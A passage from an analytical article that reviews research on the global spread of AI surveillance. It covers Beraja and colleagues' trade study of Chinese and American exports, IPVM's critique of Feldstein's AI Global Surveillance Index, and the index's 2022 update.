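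They then searched the websites and news coverage of every company in the bibliography, and did the same for companies on a commercial list of 2,878 surveillance AI firms. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250, followed by the United States with 215. China's lead is much narrower than in Feldstein's index, where Chinese firms supply 63 countries and American firms supply 32. About 85 percent of the deals came from outside China. The count includes sales to private companies as well as governments, and gives every deal equal weight. The researchers could find a price for only about 5 percent of the deals.

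To see whether politics affected these sales, Beraja and colleagues compared them with trade in other advanced products, such as robots and genomic equipment. They limited this analysis to the 100 largest economies and adjusted for the buyer's economic size and distance from the seller. They divided buyers into strong democracies, which score at least 7 on the Polity scale of political institutions, and a combined group of autocracies and weak democracies.

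China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a strong democracy, relative to its exports of other advanced products, which showed almost no political tilt. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of about 10 points, but it is statistically significant. The equivalent figure for the United States was close to zero.

This seems to contradict both Greitens and the index, but the averages in the study help to reconcile them.

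| Average number of deals per importing country | Strong democracies | Autocracies and weak democracies |
|---|---|---|
| From all exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Strong democracies import more than twice as much surveillance AI, by number of deals, as autocracies and weak democracies do, which fits Feldstein's finding that liberal democracies are major users. They buy most of it from countries other than China, which accounts for about 9 percent of their deals, compared with 26 percent for autocracies and weak democracies. The gap between the two groups in purchases from China is only 0.6 deals per country, so a simple count of adopting countries can fail to show it. The gap becomes clearer once the analysis accounts for strong democracies' tendency to be richer and import more of almost everything.

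The same adjustment explains a more surprising claim in the study, that autocracies and weak democracies are "more likely to import surveillance AI". The claim is relative to their imports of other advanced technology. They are 3.8 percentage points less likely than strong democracies to trade with a given exporter in those other products, but the study's estimates imply a gap of only 0.5 points for surveillance AI. These countries therefore show an unusual interest in surveillance AI compared with other high-tech imports, but they do not import more of it overall than strong democracies do.

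Beraja and colleagues also tested the argument about soft loans with their data. Countries that received more Chinese aid were no more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI. The estimate for Chinese financing alone was positive but just short of statistical significance at the usual level. The test used each country's total receipts from China, so it can't show whether a particular loan secured the deal in Mauritius or the Philippines. The results do suggest that cheap credit is not the main reason autocracies favour Chinese systems.

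### Unrest and the demand for Chinese systems

Political unrest may be a better explanation. Beraja and colleagues measured it with a database of events, such as protests and violence, drawn from news reports around the world. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a large increase, autocracies and weak democracies were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI that year. They found no such pattern in strong democracies, in imports of American surveillance AI, or in imports of other advanced Chinese technology.

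The researchers take this as a sign that unrest causes governments to buy, partly because imports were not rising beforehand. The timing is suggestive but doesn't rule out other explanations. For example, a government that decides to tighten its control may provoke protests and order cameras in the same year. The measure of unrest is also very broad, since it includes demands, investigations and expressions of disapproval. Both this measure and the record of deals depend partly on news coverage, and the basic estimate is only borderline statistically significant.

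Evidence about what happens after governments buy the technology is even weaker. Election quality declined in autocracies and weak democracies that imported more Chinese surveillance AI during periods of high unrest. One of the 21 countries with above-median imports of this kind later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 with lower imports. Beraja and colleagues suggest that both the imports and the decline in elections may result from a government's wider effort to strengthen its control, and they don't claim that the technology caused the decline. They found that imports of Chinese weapons also rose during unrest.

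If demand matters this much, limiting Chinese sales may achieve less than American officials hope. Bulelani Jili, who studies the spread of Chinese surveillance technology, argued in a report for the Atlantic Council (2022) that Beijing's promotion and the ambitions of local governments together drive that spread. In *Why US Warnings About Chinese Technology Fall Short* (2026), he wrote that most governments want to draw on several suppliers rather than align with China or the United States. He takes the risks of Chinese systems seriously but thinks treating them as an exceptional threat overlooks a wider global trade in intrusive technology.

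The trade data give him some support. Beraja and colleagues found that the quality of elections also declined in autocracies and weak democracies that had imported American surveillance AI during unrest. The estimated decline was about as large as the one for Chinese imports, though less certain.

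## How accurate was the index, and what did the 2022 update change?

IPVM checked Feldstein's sources and argued that he had missed a great deal of AI surveillance and had also counted ordinary cameras as AI. IPVM's writers know this equipment well, and five of their articles were among his sources. They were still impressed that he had got so far with so little help.

### Cameras on sale and cameras in use

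According to IPVM, AI cameras were far more widespread than the index's list of 75 countries suggested. Hikvision had made AI a standard part of its range and was selling it in virtually every country. An American web shop stocked the same model of facial recognition camera that Hikvision used in Xinjiang. The previous year, Hikvision had taken a promotional tour for its AI products to 71 cities in 20 European countries, and another to ten cities in South Africa. Dozens of other Chinese manufacturers had similar products, and anyone could buy a cheap facial recognition camera on Amazon.

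Feldstein replied that he wanted to document government use at scale, and that his research also covered tools other than video, such as policing algorithms. This answers most of the objection. A camera on sale in a country may end up in a warehouse or a shopping centre, so its availability is weak evidence that the police there use it. But a police force can build up a system from cheap cameras without a large contract or a press release, and Feldstein's method would tend to miss it.

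IPVM also thought the index compared countries misleadingly, because China uses AI surveillance far more heavily than Western democracies do. None of the replies IPVM printed addresses this point. Feldstein had deliberately avoided grading countries, so the objection applies less to his claims than to what readers may conclude from the index's ticks.

Some of the sources had nothing to do with government surveillance. Besides the Canadian items on Markham and the shopping malls, IPVM pointed to a Microsoft document about Canadian AI development, which Feldstein's printed replies do not mention. He renamed the tag on items like Markham's to "smart city (non-surveillance)" to make it clearer that they did not count. The index ticks Canada for facial recognition and smart policing, and IPVM did not show that either tick was wrong.

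### Ordinary cameras counted as AI

IPVM's best evidence concerned Axis, a Swedish camera maker. Feldstein's library included Axis case studies from China and South Korea, both published in 2009, and a 2013 one from Argentina. All three described basic network cameras. The Argentine project also included software to read licence plates, but another company supplied it. The 2009 studies also predate 2012, the earliest year Feldstein gives for his sources.

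IPVM found similar problems with two companies the table lists for the United States. One source for the camera maker Pelco mentioned only a press release about a partnership with IBM, and the other was a market report that named Pelco without evidence. The only source for Infinova, another camera maker, was a case study of conventional cameras on the Los Angeles Metro.

Feldstein accepted that he had improperly included some of this material. He said he had updated the index and that future public versions would reflect the changes. He also defended his general approach, saying he had done his best to separate AI from other technology and had discounted many sources as a result.

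The corrections do not appear in every copy. A copy of the paper from September 2024 still lists Axis for China, South Korea and Argentina, and Pelco and Infinova for the United States. Carnegie Endowment (2019) also posted the table as a separate file, so Feldstein may have made the changes there.

Deleting these companies would probably not remove any countries from the list, because the 11 rows of the table that name Axis, Pelco or Infinova each name at least two other companies. The mistakes matter more when the index is used to identify suppliers.

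### The key companies

For China, the table lists Axis, whose presence there IPVM called negligible, but not Megvii, a Chinese facial recognition company that did 95 percent of its business in China. IPVM added that China openly discriminates against foreign firms in such projects. The row begins with "Mult", for multiple suppliers, so Feldstein had not overlooked the Chinese industry. But it then lists two European and four American companies, which gives an odd picture of who equips the Chinese police. For the United States, the table omits BriefCam, whose video analysis software IPVM described as the most common AI service in American police departments.

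Some of IPVM's other examples are weaker. It objected that the table lists the Chinese company SenseTime only under Mongolia, although SenseTime was planning to triple its Singapore staff to 300. But a company can have a large office in a country without having a government contract there. Panasonic appears under Thailand, although IPVM wrote that it was missing from the table. IPVM wanted it listed for Japan, partly because five major Japanese airports used its facial recognition. If those systems check passports, Feldstein's rules exclude them.

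The weaknesses of this column also affect the ranking of suppliers. IPVM thought that Huawei and IBM did well largely because they had documented their city projects better than their competitors had. IBM ranked high even though it had cancelled its video analytics programme in spring 2019. Hikvision was listed in only one more country than NEC, although IPVM said that Hikvision and Dahua, another Chinese camera maker, sold AI products in most of the world. Feldstein's chart of leading companies left out Dahua, although his table lists it in six countries, as many as Cisco.

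Feldstein did not answer these points one by one, but said he did not want to omit companies completely and wanted to be accurate about who supplied what. IPVM sympathised and admitted its own staff would find it hard to name the key companies in more than 70 countries. Huawei's lead over Hikvision, about 50 countries to 15, is probably too large for publicity alone to explain. The companies lower down are so close that a few missed projects could change their order.

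### Is "at least 75" a floor?

The index's figure of "at least seventy-five" countries is a reliable minimum only if all 75 entries are correct. Feldstein may have missed systems in other countries, which would make the true number higher. But the number would be lower if he listed any country because of ordinary cameras, or because of a project that a vendor announced and nobody built.

At least seven countries have a tick for only one of the three technologies: Algeria, Ghana, Hong Kong, Ivory Coast, Nigeria, Taiwan and Zambia. If that tick is wrong, the country does not belong in the index. The index may also omit countries that do use AI surveillance, including any of the eight that Feldstein left out for lack of firm evidence and any others whose police bought their systems quietly.

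An undercount seems more likely than an overcount, though nobody has measured either kind of error. IPVM's clearest examples of ordinary cameras come from countries for which the table names several other suppliers, and IPVM did not identify any country that was listed by mistake.

In their trade study, Beraja and colleagues confirmed AI trade deals in only 313 of the 1,300 items in Feldstein's bibliography, but this does not measure how accurate the index was. An item can be good evidence of surveillance without mentioning an international sale, and the bibliography also includes items that Feldstein kept but did not count, such as the one on Markham. The remaining 987 items are therefore a mixture of sound evidence, background and mistakes, in unknown proportions.

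Estimating the index's error rate would require drawing a random sample of ticks and checking whether the sources for each one show a government using AI. Beraja and colleagues ran a comparable check on their own software. They read all 206 items about Google that the software had rejected and found that two were AI trade deals. IPVM's examples can't provide an error rate because its writers looked for mistakes instead of sampling entries at random.

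### The 2022 edition

Feldstein updated the index in March 2022 and released it through Mendeley Data, an online repository for research data. *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)* (Feldstein, 2022) listed 97 of 179 countries, or 54 percent. It also described the companies as "frequently mentioned" instead of "key", which better describes what a search of public documents can find.

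| | 2019 edition | 2022 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Countries studied | 176 | 179 |
| Countries using the technology | 75 | 97 |
| Smart or safe city platforms | 56 | 64 |
| Facial recognition | 64 | 78 |
| Smart policing | 52 or 53 | 69 |
| Social media surveillance | Not a category | 38 |
| Period of most sources | 2017–2019 | 2017–2022 |

The two editions measured different things, so these totals don't show that 22 more governments took up AI surveillance in two and a half years. The later edition covers "AI and big data" surveillance, which could include systems that search large collections of records with little or no AI. Feldstein does not define "big data" in his description of the edition, so it is hard to tell how much this affected the total.

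He also added social media surveillance as a category. In the 2019 paper, Feldstein had classed social media monitoring with phone tapping as communications surveillance, separate from AI surveillance. In his 2022 essay, *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance*, he writes that the 2019 index measured four types of system, including social media monitoring, but it measured three.

At least 78 of the 97 countries have one of the three original technologies, because 78 have facial recognition. The new category can therefore explain the inclusion of at most 19 countries. Counting only the original technologies, the total rose by between 3 and 22 countries from 75 in 2019.

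Even that increase would not necessarily reflect new purchases. Feldstein built both editions from the same online library, and the second still uses some sources from as early as 2012. If a city installed its cameras in 2018 and he found the evidence in 2021, the country would appear as a new user in 2022. Feldstein called the COVID-19 pandemic "a boon for surveillance vendors", and some governments did buy systems in these years, but the two totals aren't enough to tell how many.

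### Democracies in the second edition

The National Endowment for Democracy, a US foundation that supports democracy abroad, published Feldstein's essay in a report on AI surveillance. In the essay, he counted 52 of the 97 countries as democracies (54 percent), compared with 45 of 75 (60 percent) in the 2019 table.

Feldstein changed how he classified countries, which may make autocracies seem to have been catching up. He now used V-Dem's classes, with data for 2021, instead of averaging three ratings. India, Ivory Coast, Malaysia, the Philippines, Serbia and Singapore were electoral democracies in the 2019 table and electoral autocracies in the essay. Armenia moved the other way. Reclassifying only these seven countries in the 2019 table would lower its share of democracies to 53 percent, and the apparent decline in that share would disappear. Some of the countries had also become less democratic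 in the meantime, so the change of method is not the only reason for the new labels.

Feldstein was most concerned about what he called swing states, meaning weak democracies and regimes that mix democratic and autocratic features. He identified 67 of them and found AI surveillance in 44, or 66 percent. That leaves 53 of the other 112 countries, or 47 percent. He chose the group using V-Dem's scores and his own qualitative judgement, so a different selection might change the gap between the two rates.

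He argued that these countries were especially at risk because their courts, legislatures and media were often too weak to check abuse. Campaigners still had some room to challenge new systems, however. He found evidence of worrying practices in some of these countries, including India, Nigeria and Singapore. Indian police, for example, were using facial recognition in sweeps that often targeted poor neighbourhoods with many Muslims and migrants. Elsewhere, he wrote, significant patterns of abuse had not emerged or had not come to light.

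Feldstein therefore recommended that governments publish regular risk assessments of the AI their agencies use, and assess the effects on human rights before deploying a system. He also proposed a permanent international body, with members from governments, companies and civil society, to work on surveillance.

### Systems that disappointed

The essay also gives reasons to doubt that every system in the index had much effect. Crime in the province around Lahore did not fall after the city got its cameras, and Feldstein described a smart city project in Kenya that had barely progressed in thirteen years. People he consulted in the Philippines called the government's Chinese surveillance technology largely "security theater", meant to intimidate but with no real effect on public safety. He suggested that governments might lack the capacity or expertise to run such systems, or that the parts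 might not work together.

These examples do not show how common failure is. Crime figures for a whole province are an imprecise test of cameras in one city, and the account from the Philippines is opinion. Feldstein quoted Greitens's judgement that rigorous evidence on the effects of Chinese platforms abroad was "thin to nonexistent".

In his summary of the 2022 edition, Feldstein wrote that governments in the 97 countries "have acquired" AI surveillance capabilities and that the countries are "actively using" them. Contracts and launch announcements are much better evidence of acquisition than of use, which is a problem for the totals. Projects can stall after a government has signed for them. In the Philippines, pressure from campaigners and legislators caused long delays in funding a Huawei project called Safe Philippines.

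### The index since 2022

The 2022 update seems to be the latest edition. Version 4, dated 6 June 2022, was still the newest version on Mendeley Data in February 2026. At that time, the Carnegie Endowment's page for the index still showed the 2019 edition, which covers 176 countries, with no mention of the update.

Researchers have also kept using the older edition. Beraja and colleagues started their 2025 trade study from its bibliography. Their results also held when they used only the deals from Feldstein's sources, so the gaps in his bibliography do not seem to have distorted their conclusions. They loosely described his work as a compilation of companies' announcements of overseas deals, although he also used many other kinds of sources and counted systems that governments bought from domestic suppliers.

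Feldstein's broader *Digital Repression Index 2003-2022* (2023) estimated how much governments use digital repression and how much capacity they have for it. Feldstein and Joshi's *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026) reported that the average digital repression score rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. These scores cover surveillance, censorship, internet shutdowns and disinformation together, so they do not show how many countries use AI surveillance.

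Feldstein and Joshi named the spread of AI as a big factor in the increase, and wrote that in 2021 "a small number of repressive states" had been its main users. That is hard to reconcile with Feldstein's 2019 index, which already listed 75 countries, most of them democracies. The two accounts are compatible only if they meant the use of AI for repression, which the index did not record.
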